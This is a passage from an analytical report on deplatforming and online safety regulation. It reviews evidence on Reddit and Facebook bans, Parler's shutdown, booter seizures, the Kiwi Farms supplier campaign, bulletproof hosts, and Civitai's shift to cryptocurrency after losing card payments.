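*Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) examined how removing the leaders of hate organisations from Facebook affected their followers. In each of six operations, Facebook removed several hundred core members of an organisation at once. The researchers tracked 26,359 people who had seen or responded to those members' posts, and compared audiences whose leaders had been removed with audiences whose leaders were still there but would be removed later. The average follower had been seeing 4.9 hateful posts a day, and this fell by about 10% after the removals. It fell even excluding the organisations' own posts, so followers were also seeing less hate from other people.

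The most devoted followers instead read and posted more hateful material at first. Within two months, they too were reading and posting less of it than the researchers would have expected without the removals.

Both authors worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, and outsiders cannot obtain the individual-level data to check the results. The data also cover only Facebook. Thomas and Wahedi argue that the devoted followers must have had nowhere else to follow the organisation, because otherwise they would have become less active on Facebook straight away. But an angry follower could post more on Facebook and join a Telegram channel in the same week. The devoted followers' later drop in activity on Facebook could mean that they had lost interest or that they had moved.

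### Communities that set up their own sites

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. r/The_Donald was for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels was for "involuntary celibates", men who believe their looks doom them to loneliness and often blame women for it. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017 and stopped most users of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020. Leaders of both communities set up replacement websites and organised the move. The researchers compared each community's last 120 days on Reddit with its first 120 days on the new site.

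In the study, daily posts dropped suddenly at the time of the move, by 55% of their earlier average for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels, but posting later recovered. According to the study's trend lines, the incel community wrote about 4,840 posts a day just before the ban, 2,190 just after it and 4,730 four months later.

The same trend lines allow a rough estimate of the displacement share over the whole 120 days. The "expected" column extends each community's growth on Reddit as if nothing had happened:

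| Average per day after the move | Expected on Reddit | On the new site | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald: posts | 27,200 | 20,000 | 74% |
| r/The_Donald: people posting | 7,830 | 3,880 | 50% |
| r/The_Donald: newcomers | 185 | 137 | 74% |
| r/Incels: posts | 6,010 | 3,460 | 58% |
| r/Incels: people posting | 1,190 | 240 | 20% |
| r/Incels: newcomers | 279 | 10 | 3% |

The incel site thus had more than half of the expected posts but only a fifth of the expected people, and almost no newcomers. The estimates assume that growth on Reddit would have continued in a straight line. They also leave out people who went elsewhere, including incels who joined another subreddit. The shares for r/The_Donald are probably too high, because the protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 raised activity on its new site and would have done so on Reddit too. Some of its "newcomers" were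 old members using new names.

Posts per person rose on both new sites, mainly because casual members had not moved. The researchers matched usernames across sites and found that the people who moved had already been unusually active on Reddit. After the move, the typical matched user posted about 40% less in the Trump community and 30% less in the incel one.

Toxicity changed differently in the two communities after they moved. Among matched users of r/The_Donald, the share of posts that Google's software rated as severely toxic rose by about 32%. Among matched incels, that share didn't change significantly, although their use of hostile words rose by 10%. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the Trump supporters became more toxic because Reddit was no longer moderating them. If so, some of the increase may have come from people writing what they already wanted to write, rather than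 from the move making them more extreme.

Other studies have more often found an increase in toxicity. Monti and colleagues found that on Voat, the share of toxic comments rose from 21% to 30% among former members of a subreddit for QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal, and from 29% to 36% among former members of r/fatpeoplehate. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* cites an analysis in which people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more toxic and more active on Gab.

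### Parler's six weeks offline

Parler's shutdown tested what happens when a whole social network goes offline. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and it returned with another host on 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used data from Americans who were paid to let the Nielsen Company track their devices, so it could count people who only read, whom studies of posts miss.

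They compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe networks, such as Gab and Rumble, but had spent little or no time on Parler. The calculation is called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{Parler users' change}) - (\text{other users' change})$$

Subtracting the other users' change removes anything that affected both groups, such as the general excitement about politics that January. Two separate panels, one for computers and one for phones, gave these results:

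| Effect on the chance of a visit on a given day | Computers | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 percentage points | −17.6 percentage points |
| Other fringe networks | +10.9 percentage points | +15.9 percentage points |

Dividing the second row by the first gives displacement shares of about 147% on computers and 90% on phones. Both figures are imprecise because the groups were small and someone who visited two networks on the same day counts towards both rows. It is safer to conclude, as the researchers do, that the shutdown did not significantly change these people's total use of fringe networks.

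The study covers only six weeks of exceptional political unrest, and a visit does not show what someone read. But it is the best evidence here that displacement can be nearly complete, because it followed the same people across ten other networks.

Banning an individual seems to work better. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that influencers received less attention across the internet after they were banned. A likely reason for the difference is that a banned influencer's fans have to find that particular person again, whereas a Parler user could find similar politics on several rival platforms.

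### Police action against illegal markets

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, and some buyers are teenagers trying to disrupt a school exam or knock an opponent out of a game. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domain names of 48 of the largest booters. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), some of whom had helped the police prepare the operation, measured what followed in *Assessing the Aftermath*.

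Of the 48 booters, 25 came back under new names, half of them within 19 hours. Their new addresses drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones had. Judged by visits alone, the operation would look like a clear success.

The number of attacks followed a different pattern, falling at first but returning to normal within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues had four sources of attack data, including decoy machines that attackers tried to exploit and the totals that booters advertised. After allowing for trends and seasons, they estimated an initial fall of between 13% and 43%, depending on the source. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so the police may have caused only part of the fall.

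Much of the recovery came from smaller booters that set up afterwards. Two large ones, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters advertised, also survived. The recovery was mostly replacement, with other sellers meeting demand that the police had not reduced. The researchers could not trace individual buyers, but a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites tried more than one of them, which means many customers already knew of alternatives.

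Drug markets seem to have recovered even more strongly. After the FBI closed Silk Road, an anonymous online drug market, in 2013, the researchers Kyle Soska and Nicolas Christin tracked the markets that followed. Reason's *After Silk Road, Online Illicit Marketplaces for Drugs and Weapons Grow* quotes their conclusion that the closure "spawned an entire, dynamic, online anonymous marketplace ecosystem". According to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, they estimated that total sales were $300,000 to $500,000 a day and growing fast.

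These figures show that closing the best-known market did not end the trade. They are weaker evidence that the closure caused the growth, because online drug dealing was new and might have grown as fast with Silk Road still open. Publicity may explain part of the growth. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets* cites researchers who argue that police operations give these markets free advertising.

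### When communities shrink and when they move

The studies disagree partly because they looked in different places:

| Target | Main measures | Time covered afterwards | Where researchers looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two subreddits, 2015 | Hate words, posting | 5 to 7 months | Reddit |
| About 2,000 subreddits, 2020 | Slurs, comments | 6 months | Reddit |
| Leaders of hate organisations | Hateful posts seen and written | About 2 months | Facebook |
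| r/The_Donald and r/Incels | Posts, people, toxicity | 4 months | One new site each |
| Parler | Daily visits | 6 weeks | Parler and ten other networks |
| Attack-for-hire sites | Visits, attacks | 6 months | Attacks from any seller |

The three studies that looked only at the company that took action all found less hate there. The three that looked beyond it found that at least half of the posts, visits or attacks reappeared. The second group is the better guide to what online safety laws achieve because a regulator has to care about the total across all sites, even if a company can reasonably ask only whether its own site improved.

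Communities move most easily when somewhere suitable is already open. Parler's users had several similar networks to choose from. By contrast, members of r/fatpeoplehate tried to start more than 99 copies on Reddit, and Reddit quickly banned those too. Reddit hid r/The_Donald from its search results about eight months before it stopped most members from posting, and the moderators used that time to build a replacement site and advertise it to members. Acting without warning may therefore help. *Bad Gateway* (2025), a report summarised by VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, found that extremist websites can lose popularity when a supplier drops them, especially without warning. Ofcom can rarely act without warning, because it must give an operator its provisional findings and wait for a reply.

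Communities may also move to a messaging app rather than another website. In *Binge, Bot, Repeat*, Gyawali, Kaur and colleagues (2026) examined 1,057 Telegram channels that share pirated films and television. They say police and legal action against piracy websites drove the trade to Telegram, but they did not measure the trade before and after that action.

Committed members seem more likely than casual ones to stay with a community after a ban or takedown. When Reddit banned the QAnon forum r/GreatAwakening in 2018, an estimated 32% of its members left Reddit and joined Voat, compared with 4% of r/fatpeoplehate's members after that forum was banned. Those who left Reddit completely posted almost as much on Voat as before, and many resumed talking to the same people. Monti and colleagues think QAnon had become part of its members' identity, whereas mocking fat people was a casual activity.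 The two bans were three years apart, so other things may also have differed. HackerNoon's *How hard is it to deplatform online hate communities* reports that the harassment forum Kiwi Farms lost about 87% of its casual users and half of its core users when companies cut off its services.

A community that moves from Reddit to its own website loses the newcomers who would have come across it by chance through Reddit's search results and front page. This should hurt a community most if its members don't stay long. The incel site attracted about ten new posters a day, so it could have shrunk a great deal over several years, but none of these studies ran long enough to show whether it did.

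Reddit could ban every copy of r/fatpeoplehate because it controlled the whole site, but police have no such control over the internet. When they seized 11 booters (DDoS-for-hire sites) in May 2023, including nine they had seized before, all 11 came back and the number of attacks barely changed. Those nine also came back faster than before, typically getting a new address working within an hour of registering it. Pirates on Telegram prepare for removal by telling subscribers to join a backup channel.

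The police arrested seven people around the time of the first operation, and 23 of the 48 booters never returned. One operator told customers that the business had become too risky, and others offered their code for sale or looked for ordinary programming work. People on a large hacking forum were also more afraid of arrest than five years earlier. This suggests that arrests can make some operators quit, but they coincided with the seizures, so the effect of the arrests alone is unknown.

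Warning customers may be a cheaper way to reduce demand. In 2017 and 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

### Smaller but more extreme

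When fewer people write worse things, the net effect depends on how much worse. If a new site keeps 58% of a community's posts, as the incel site did, each post would have to do about 1.7 times as much harm to cancel the benefit. At 74%, the figure for r/The_Donald, a multiple of 1.35 would be enough:

$$\text{break-even harm per post} = \frac{1}{\text{share of posts that continue}}$$

Matched users of r/The_Donald wrote toxic posts about 1.32 times as often on the new site as they had on Reddit. If that held for everyone on the new site, the number of toxic posts would have been almost the same as if the community had stayed on Reddit. The incels' toxicity did not rise significantly, so they probably wrote fewer toxic posts in total.

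The number of toxic posts is only a rough measure of harm, however. Software that detects rude language can miss a politely worded plan for violence. One attack by someone radicalised in the smaller group could do more harm than thousands of insults, but attacks are too rare for studies of one or two communities to measure. On the other hand, an insult does less damage on a site its targets never visit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues concede that they cannot say whether halving a community's posts would be worthwhile if each user became 10% more toxic.

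The answer may also change over time. Any increase in extremity tends to appear within weeks, while the benefit of recruiting fewer people builds up over years. A ban that looks harmful after four months could therefore prove worthwhile after four years.

The benefit of shrinking the communities that Ofcom and eSafety pursue depends on which members leave. Driving newcomers away is especially useful on a suicide forum, where reading the material does the harm. It helps less on a sexual deepfake forum, because a small group of committed uploaders, like the one that supplied nearly all of MrDeepfakes' videos, can keep making new images of women after most of the audience has gone.

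## Do sites under pressure move to hosts that resist regulators?

Sites that lose a hosting or protection company usually come back with another one, and a few end up with companies that advertise their indifference to complaints. But in the best-documented cases, companies chose to drop the site without an order from a regulator. Online safety laws give operators less reason to move, because blocking visitors from the regulator's country is easier and will often satisfy the regulator.

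### What a forum depends on

A forum's owner usually buys four services from other companies:

| Service | What it does | Some suppliers | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | Reserves the site's name, so that people who type it reach the site | GoDaddy, Namecheap | The name may stop working until another registrar accepts it |
| Hosting | Stores the site and sends its pages to visitors | Amazon, GoDaddy, OVH | The site goes offline until a copy runs elsewhere |
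| Network connection | Carries traffic between the host and the rest of the internet | Lumen, Zayo | Many visitors cannot reach the site, although its server still works |
| Attack protection | Filters out the traffic floods of denial-of-service attacks | Cloudflare | The site stays up until somebody attacks it |

Many sites never need attack protection, but a forum with enemies does, because booters make attacks cheap.

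Losing a service provider is less final than being banned from Reddit, because Reddit controls everything its users have posted. The owner of an independent forum can keep a full copy and restore it on another company's servers. MrDeepfakes' operators reported losing data as well as a provider, which may help explain why the site did not return.

### Which companies serve hate and disinformation sites

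Most misinformation sites use the same companies as other websites. Han, Kumar and Durumeric (2022), in *On the Infrastructure Providers That Support Misinformation Websites*, traced the suppliers of 440 misinformation sites in August and September 2021. Cloudflare delivered the pages of 34% of them, compared with 20% of a sample of ordinary websites. It also served nine of the 30 sites labelled as hate speech in the researchers' source list. GoDaddy was the registrar for 42% of the misinformation sites and 24% of the ordinary ones.

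Cloudflare attracts sites partly because it offers free protection against attacks. Of the 11 Cloudflare sites for which the researchers had an attack date, four had switched to Cloudflare within days of the attack. Its tolerant content rules probably attracted sites too.

The pattern was similar for QAnon. *No Calm in The Storm* (Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric, 2021) identified 324 QAnon websites, 150 of which were served by three mainstream companies (Automattic, Google and Cloudflare). Eleven used VanwaTech, a little-known provider until it took on the message board 8kun, formerly 8chan, after Cloudflare dropped the site.

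Most hate and disinformation sites have not needed a host that resists pressure, because no mainstream company has refused them. Han and colleagues found that when a company did refuse a site, it nearly always reappeared with another supplier. Cloudflare and several registrars dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer after a white supremacist rally in Virginia in 2017. The site struggled to stay online for more than two years before settling on VanwaTech and a Russian registrar.

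That finding may not hold for small sites. The sites that companies dropped were mostly notorious and had large followings, while the alternatives to Cloudflare's free protection could cost up to $1,000 a month. The study was also likely to miss sites that had closed for good. The researchers started with a 2017 list of 826 entries and removed 314 because the site was unreachable or its domain name no longer led to any content. Some of those sites may have closed after losing a supplier.

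### The campaign against Kiwi Farms

*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023), the most thorough study of what happens when many suppliers withdraw, describes the 2022 campaign against Kiwi Farms as probably the most extensive effort by technology companies to shut down a single site. Kiwi Farms members harass people and publish their private details. Their targets include feminists and transgender, disabled and autistic people, some of whom have killed themselves.

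Companies had refused to serve the forum before, with little effect. In July 2021 its registrar, DreamHost, gave it 14 days to find another registrar, and it stayed online.

In August 2022 a forum member falsely told police in London, Ontario, that a transgender activist had committed murders and was planning more. On 22 August, after police had raided her home, she began a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum. Cloudflare at first declined. It argued that refusing a customer over its content would set a bad precedent, and said that if it had to police content, it would rather follow a court order than public opinion. Three days later it changed its mind, citing an "immediate threat to human life". Others followed:

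- 3 September: Cloudflare withdrew its protection. Posting fell by about 20%, and the forum stayed up under another domain name.
- 5 September: DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, withdrew as well.
- 15 September: a third protection company, DiamWall, left, and so did a domain supplier.
- 19 to 26 September: the forum was completely offline.
- 23 to 29 October: it went offline again when Zayo, one of the internet's largest network carriers, refused to carry its traffic.
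- 30 October: it returned and stayed up, apart from short interruptions, on servers run by a company that its owner had founded.

Three more of the largest carriers, Lumen, Arelion and GTT, blocked the forum at times. Only about 15 companies in the world are of that rank.

Vu and colleagues had unusually complete data, with all 10.1 million public posts made on the forum since it opened in 2013, 525,000 messages from its two Telegram channels and 4.6 million posts from its main rival. To track readers who did not post, they used estimates of daily visits to six of the forum's domain names from Similarweb, a web analytics company. They compared July and August 2022 with the months after Cloudflare withdrew.

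Publicity helped the forum at first. When Cloudflare withdrew, searches for the forum rose sevenfold and visits rose by about half, though only for a few days. When one domain name stopped working, visitors tried the next, and members turned to Telegram while the forum was down. At times in October and November, the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum alone had before the campaign. The higher count does not mean harassment had increased, because members may write several short chat messages instead of one forum post.

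Most of this displacement was temporary. Members returned to Kiwi Farms once it was stable, Telegram activity gradually declined, and nearly all visits went back to the main domain. The rival forum never gained significant activity. But posts, threads, active users and visits at Kiwi Farms were all about half their previous levels.

The rival's activity held steady over the same months, so a general decline in such forums is unlikely to explain the fall, and the campaign probably caused most of it. The study's best-known figures, the loss of 87% of casual members and half of core members, are less reliable. They seem to count everyone who had posted since 2013, and some must have lost interest years before the campaign.

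### Failure or partial success?

The campaigners wanted to get rid of the forum and failed. Vu and colleagues say so too, but they accept that halving its activity might count as a success if the aim was only to damage it.

The campaign was fairly effective at reducing posting overall. Kiwi Farms kept about half its posting activity, slightly less than the incel community kept after Reddit banned it, and little of the lost activity seems to have moved elsewhere. However, the researchers could not see into private groups, so some may have moved there.

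However, a drop in posts does not necessarily mean less harassment. About 2,500 core members remained, each writing around three posts a day instead of 3.5, and far fewer people than that can make someone's life miserable. The owner also still had the old threads, so past victims' details could go back online with the forum. Nearly 1,500 newcomers joined, and their posts were at first about twice as toxic as usual, though within weeks they were no worse than anyone else's. Nobody had the police reports or victims' complaints needed to show whether offline harassment fell.

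It is also uncertain how long the reduction lasted. Vu and colleagues write that after further attacks and outages the forum later regained its activity from "before the interruption", which may mean before the 2022 campaign or only before a later outage. The forum was still online in April 2025, when it announced its UK geoblock.

The forum's owner was more persistent than the campaigners. They posted nearly 900 tweets on their busiest day in August but almost none within a few weeks, and the activist declared the forum dead and moved on. The owner had the technical skill to repair the site and kept working on it. The researchers therefore doubt that cutting off suppliers can do much unless the authorities can also arrest or otherwise stop the person who maintains the site. That is difficult when, as here, the owner publicly condemns the crimes that some members commit.

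Before the Online Safety Act became law, they also predicted that Ofcom would do worse than the companies had. They expected a regulator that has to return to court for each new supplier to take months over steps that had taken the companies hours or days. Ofcom took 13 months to reach a decision on the suicide forum, which suggests that they were right about the speed.

### Hosts that ignore complaints

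VanwaTech described itself as neutral, but some other companies openly rent servers to criminals and promise to ignore complaints and police requests. The industry calls them bulletproof hosts. Their customers are mostly ransomware gangs and fraudsters, though they also serve the kind of forum that online safety laws target.

In October 2026 the FBI seized the website of one such host, Virtualine. According to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), Virtualine knowingly served a forum whose users sold sexual images of adults and children, including images shared without consent. From January 2026 it received complaints from police in Germany, Canada and Australia, an American child-protection centre and a victim's lawyer. It kept the forum online and helped the forum's operators build a second site for storing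 and selling the images. It had advertised that if the authorities asked about a customer, it would move that customer to an unconnected shell company.

The seizure took down the website where Virtualine advertised its services, but not its servers. On the day of the announcement, the US Department of Justice said Virtualine was still hosting the second site. The department did not announce any charges or identify the people who run Virtualine.

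Governments have also imposed sanctions on these hosts, which forbid people and businesses in the sanctioning country from dealing with them. Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*, lists the main cases:

| Host | Sanctions | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zservers | US, UK and Australia, February 2025 | Dutch police seized 127 servers that week |
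| Stark Industries | EU, May 2025 | Another company took over its infrastructure; Dutch authorities seized 800 servers a year later |
| Aeza Group | US, July 2025 | The US sanctioned an alleged front company in November |
| Media Land | US, UK and Australia, November 2025 | Service collapsed in April 2026 |

Krebs on Security's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) reports that a leak warned Stark's owners of the sanctions about 12 days early, and that they moved much of the business to a new company in Moldova. In June the business reappeared under a different name and a Dutch company's control, according to *One Step Ahead* by the security firm Recorded Future. The firm judged the sanctions largely ineffective. The Dutch raid in May 2026 probably did more damage, since it removed equipment and led to two arrests.

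Officials were more hopeful about Media Land. In the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025), Paul Foster, who leads the agency's cybercrime unit, predicted that sanctions would make it harder for criminals to plan and profit from their schemes. But the service seems to have kept working for another five months. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) reports that it suddenly collapsed in late April, while its operator was under house arrest in a Russian financial fraud case. Customers then abandoned it. His arrest in Russia appears to have stopped the service when sanctions by three foreign governments had not, which fits Vu and colleagues' argument about Kiwi Farms' owner.

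Even then, demand persisted. Intel 471 found that newer and smaller hosts had replaced the old leaders, and Martin adds that former resellers ran some of them. Much the same happened after police seized the largest booters. Intel 471, which sells intelligence about these markets, did not publish customer numbers, so it is unknown how much of the trade survived.

### The gaps around small platforms

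A site does not need a bulletproof host if no authority pressures its ordinary one. Bradley argues that regulators pay too little attention to small services, partly because laws often tie duties to size. The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its strictest requirements, such as independent audits, for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Australia generally applies the same basic duties whatever a service's size. The UK is in between, with extra duties for some large services and the Ofcom taskforce for small but risky ones. Ofcom counts a service as small if its monthly users make up around 1% of the British population or less, which could still be several hundred thousand people.

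It is pointless to negotiate with the operators of some sites. Bradley ranked services by how often core Islamic State and al-Qaeda channels linked to them between April 2024 and April 2025. A chat server linked to Islamic State came first, with 15,209 links, compared with 5,807 for Telegram. Terrorists or their supporters probably ran at least five of the top 20 services themselves. To act against such a service, the authorities would have to approach the companies that supply its domain name, hosting or protection.

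Those companies were often respectable. Bradley's records list Cloudflare for six of the 20 services, including the top-ranked chat server. A company like that has a reputation and assets to protect, so it may well respond to a request that a bulletproof host would ignore. But the site may then find a worse supplier, as the Daily Stormer did.

Enforcement is also harder on networks of independently run servers that exchange posts, such as Mastodon. If someone spreads illegal footage through one of these servers, a regulator may not know whether to write to the person running it, the developers of the software or the people who maintain the shared protocol. Regulators often lack up-to-date data on where illegal material is spreading, and hostile operators sometimes publish the confidential letters regulators send them.

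Negotiation has occasionally worked. After the Buffalo shooting, Ofcom used an earlier law on video sites to persuade BitChute to improve its safety measures, and in October 2023 Ofcom announced that the site had tripled its moderation team. Eighteen months later BitChute blocked access from the UK, and Ofcom lost much of its influence over what the site shows users in other countries.

### Has online safety law made any site change host?

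The clearest changes of supplier all followed decisions by companies:

| Site | What prompted the change | What the site did |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Stormer, 2017 | Cloudflare and several registrars dropped it | Eventually found a new host and a Russian registrar |
| Gab, 2017 | An Australian registrar dropped it | Moved to another registrar |
| 8chan, 2019 | Cloudflare dropped it | Returned as 8kun with VanwaTech |
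| Parler, 2021 | Amazon dropped it | Returned with another host after several weeks |
| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Protection companies and network carriers dropped it | Moved to a company its owner had founded |

Gab's case comes closest to a move caused by law, because its domain registrar cited Australian discrimination law. But that was not an online safety law, and the registrar seems to have acted on its own reading of it. Gab also changed only its registrar, not its host.

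When Gab, BitChute and Kiwi Farms came under the UK's Online Safety Act in 2025, all three announced geoblocks. The sites that Ofcom and eSafety pursued individually withdrew from the regulator's country, added safeguards or refused to comply. None of these recorded responses was a change of host. This is only weak evidence that neither regulator has caused a site to change host, because an operator can move without announcing it.

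Virtualine was already hosting the forum about a month before the first complaints arrived, so the complaints, some of which came from Australian police, don't show that pressure drove it there. The US Department of Justice does not mention eSafety or say where the forum had been before. The operators may have chosen a bulletproof host from the start because what they were selling was illegal almost everywhere.

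Ofcom's powers also give a site little reason to change hosts, because it would still be in breach of the Act after moving. It can end the breach by effectively blocking UK users.

This could change if suppliers began to drop sites completely to avoid legal trouble. Cloudflare has said it prefers court orders, which suggests that some companies might obey a judge after resisting public pressure. A site that lost its supplier worldwide would be in the same position as Kiwi Farms in 2022, and a geoblock would not bring the supplier back.

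Han and colleagues used historical domain records to see when sites had switched to Cloudflare. Researchers could use the same method to test whether sites under investigation by Ofcom or eSafety are already changing suppliers more often than similar sites that neither regulator has approached, and whether the changes come soon after a regulator's first letter.

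## Does losing payment services push sites into cryptocurrency?

Losing card payments pushed at least one large site, the model hub Civitai, towards cryptocurrency. Four months later, fewer than half as many people were buying its credits. A rival hub under the same pressure changed its rules instead, and some nudify services still take cards through intermediaries or under false descriptions.

### How these sites raise money

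| Source of income | How it works | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | Members give money to keep a forum running | Payment firms, unless members give cryptocurrency |
| Subscriptions | Users pay monthly or yearly for extra features | Card networks and payment processors |
| Credits | Users buy the site's own currency and spend it on images | Card networks and payment processors |
| Advertising | Advertisers pay to reach the site's visitors | Advertising networks |

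Civitai sells memberships and a currency called Buzz, which users spend to generate images. It also tried advertising but, according to its *Path to Sustainability*, stopped showing ads to people browsing mature content because it was "disappointed by the quality of the ads", and then switched off its other ads too.

A site that ordinary advertising networks refuse can use fringe ones, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note, citing Papadogiannakis and colleagues (2025). They also conclude from earlier research that cutting off payments or advertising has had a limited deterrent effect. But a site that switches networks may not recover all its income, because a network that respectable advertisers avoid probably pays less per visitor.

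Nudify services mostly buy advertising instead of selling it. Meta ran at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram in the months after 10 September 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). Some services also have affiliate programmes, which pay outsiders a commission for bringing in visitors or paying customers, according to ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). A nudify service that cannot take payments will therefore struggle to pay for this promotion.

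### How a payment firm cuts off a site

When someone pays by card, the site's payment processor sends the charge through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the customer's bank. The site needs a contract with the processor, and the processor must follow the network's rules. Either company can refuse to serve the site without a court order. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* points out that a few of these firms handle most of the money people earn online and have long refused to handle payments for sexual content and sex work.

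Payment companies have not always applied their rules consistently. In 2023, the processor Stripe refused to serve the adult industry but took payments for websites that people used to make AI pornography of real people without their consent, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*.

A payment processor acting on its own can end a site's card payments worldwide in a day, whereas Ofcom would need a court order, which would cover only British users.

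### How Civitai lost its card payments

Civitai (2025) says that payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments, and that better moderation would not be enough. Civitai tightened its content rules in April but did not ban sexual material altogether.

On 20 May Civitai announced that its card processor would leave three days later, but the processor left on 22 May, a day early. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) attributed the loss to payment companies that class generative AI sites as high risk, especially sites that let users post mature content, even if the content is legal and moderated. The April rules had only been enough to start talks with specialist processors. LA Weekly reported that the old processor was uncomfortable with AI-generated pornography.

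These explanations come largely from Civitai, which had an interest in making the demand look unreasonable. 404 Media had repeatedly shown that people used the site to make sexual images of real people without their consent, so a processor had reasons for concern beyond legal pornography. Civitai banned models of real people the same month, citing payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

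If Civitai's account is right, the payment processors' pressure was poorly targeted. Banning models of real people addressed the most harmful use of the site but did not restore card payments, because the processors wanted all sexual content removed. A site in that position has little financial reason to protect the people depicted.

Civitai urged users to buy annual memberships and large packs of Buzz before the deadline. It then turned to cryptocurrency and gift cards, and planned direct bank transfers for American customers. It expected card payments to return in June, but they came back in October, and only on Civitai Green, a separate version of the site without sexual content. Stripe processes those payments.

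### What happened to income and use

The number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September, a drop of 53%. Civitai did not publish its revenue, which may have fallen by more or less than that. To keep revenue from Buzz at its April level, the remaining buyers would have had to spend more than twice as much each:

$$\frac{29{,}500}{13{,}800} \approx 2.1$$

That seems unlikely, since Civitai described these months as "survival mode".

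Losing card payments probably did not cause the whole fall. People who stocked up on Buzz in May had less need to buy more in September. The ban on models of real people may have driven away customers who had come for them. Civitai also withdrew from the UK on 24 July, according to the notice reproduced in *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, so any British buyers in the April figure were gone by September.

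The number of buyers can also fall without use falling, because someone who downloads a model and runs it at home does not need Buzz to make images. Banning a model doesn't remove existing copies. Users saved Civitai's models of real people before the site deleted them, then uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

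Civitai survived and continued to attract new users. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's updates, shows it adding features almost every week in autumn 2026. A fault that began on 26 August blocked email sign-in for people who typed a capital letter before the @ in their address. By 4 September it had affected 898 addresses, most of them belonging to people trying to join. Few people type their address that way, so the total number of new users was probably much larger.

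By then Civitai was running two main sites, one of which allowed sexual content. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026) says the mature site has taken only cryptocurrency since a split in April 2026. Sogni competes for Civitai's customers, so this is weak evidence, though the release notes mention both members who pay by card and a screen for depositing Bitcoin.

### Fewer customers, but less pressure

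Paying in cryptocurrency is harder than paying by card. The customer usually has to open an account with an exchange, buy the currency and send it to the right address, and a mistake can be permanent. Civitai warns in its release notes that deposits below the minimum cannot be recovered. Casual customers are the most likely to give up, just as casual members are the least likely to follow a banned community to a new site.

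Some of Civitai's customers will go to a competitor that still takes cards. Sogni advertises more than 50 "uncensored" models for adults and accepts cards for all of them. Activity may therefore have fallen less than Civitai's lost revenue suggests.

A site that no longer depends on card firms has less reason to follow their rules. In October 2025, Civitai wrote that it had spent nine months learning that asking permission was "a losing game", and that it planned software to let other people run their own versions of the site. It said it wanted to prevent payment processors and governments from shutting down creative AI.

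Some evidence suggests that Civitai has used this freedom. 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI-Generated Incest and Diapers* reported that the April 2025 rules, which followed pressure from processors, banned depictions of "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. In September 2026 Civitai removed its rule against sexual content in a mind-altered state from the mature site but left the other site's terms unchanged. It still banned drugs in sexual content and depictions of non-consent. The company may have had other reasons, but the change would have been harder while its whole business depended on a card processor.

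Civitai still partly depends on card processors, however. It stopped letting people spend free Buzz on sexual images on its main site, partly because processors required this before Civitai Green could take card payments. As of November 2026, the two sites still shared model files. A processor that serves one site could object to the other, and Civitai could lose card income again.

This suggests that payment firms have the most influence before they withdraw their services, because afterwards they have nothing more to threaten. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of real celebrities because of pressure from processors. The restriction on celebrity models matters most to victims, and Tensor.Art made it without being driven into cryptocurrency.

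### How nudify services keep taking cards

Nudify services have had less need to switch to cryptocurrency, because they can often still use mainstream firms. Lakatos examined 85 nudify websites in 2025 for the publication Indicator (*AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*). Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to host or deliver 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Some took card payments using PayPal, Telegram or the cryptocurrency firms Coinbase and Mercuryo, directly or through an intermediary.

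According to Lakatos's headline, the industry earns millions. Outsiders cannot see these companies' accounts, so totals like this one and the expert estimates eSafety cited depend on assumptions about how many visitors pay and how much they pay.

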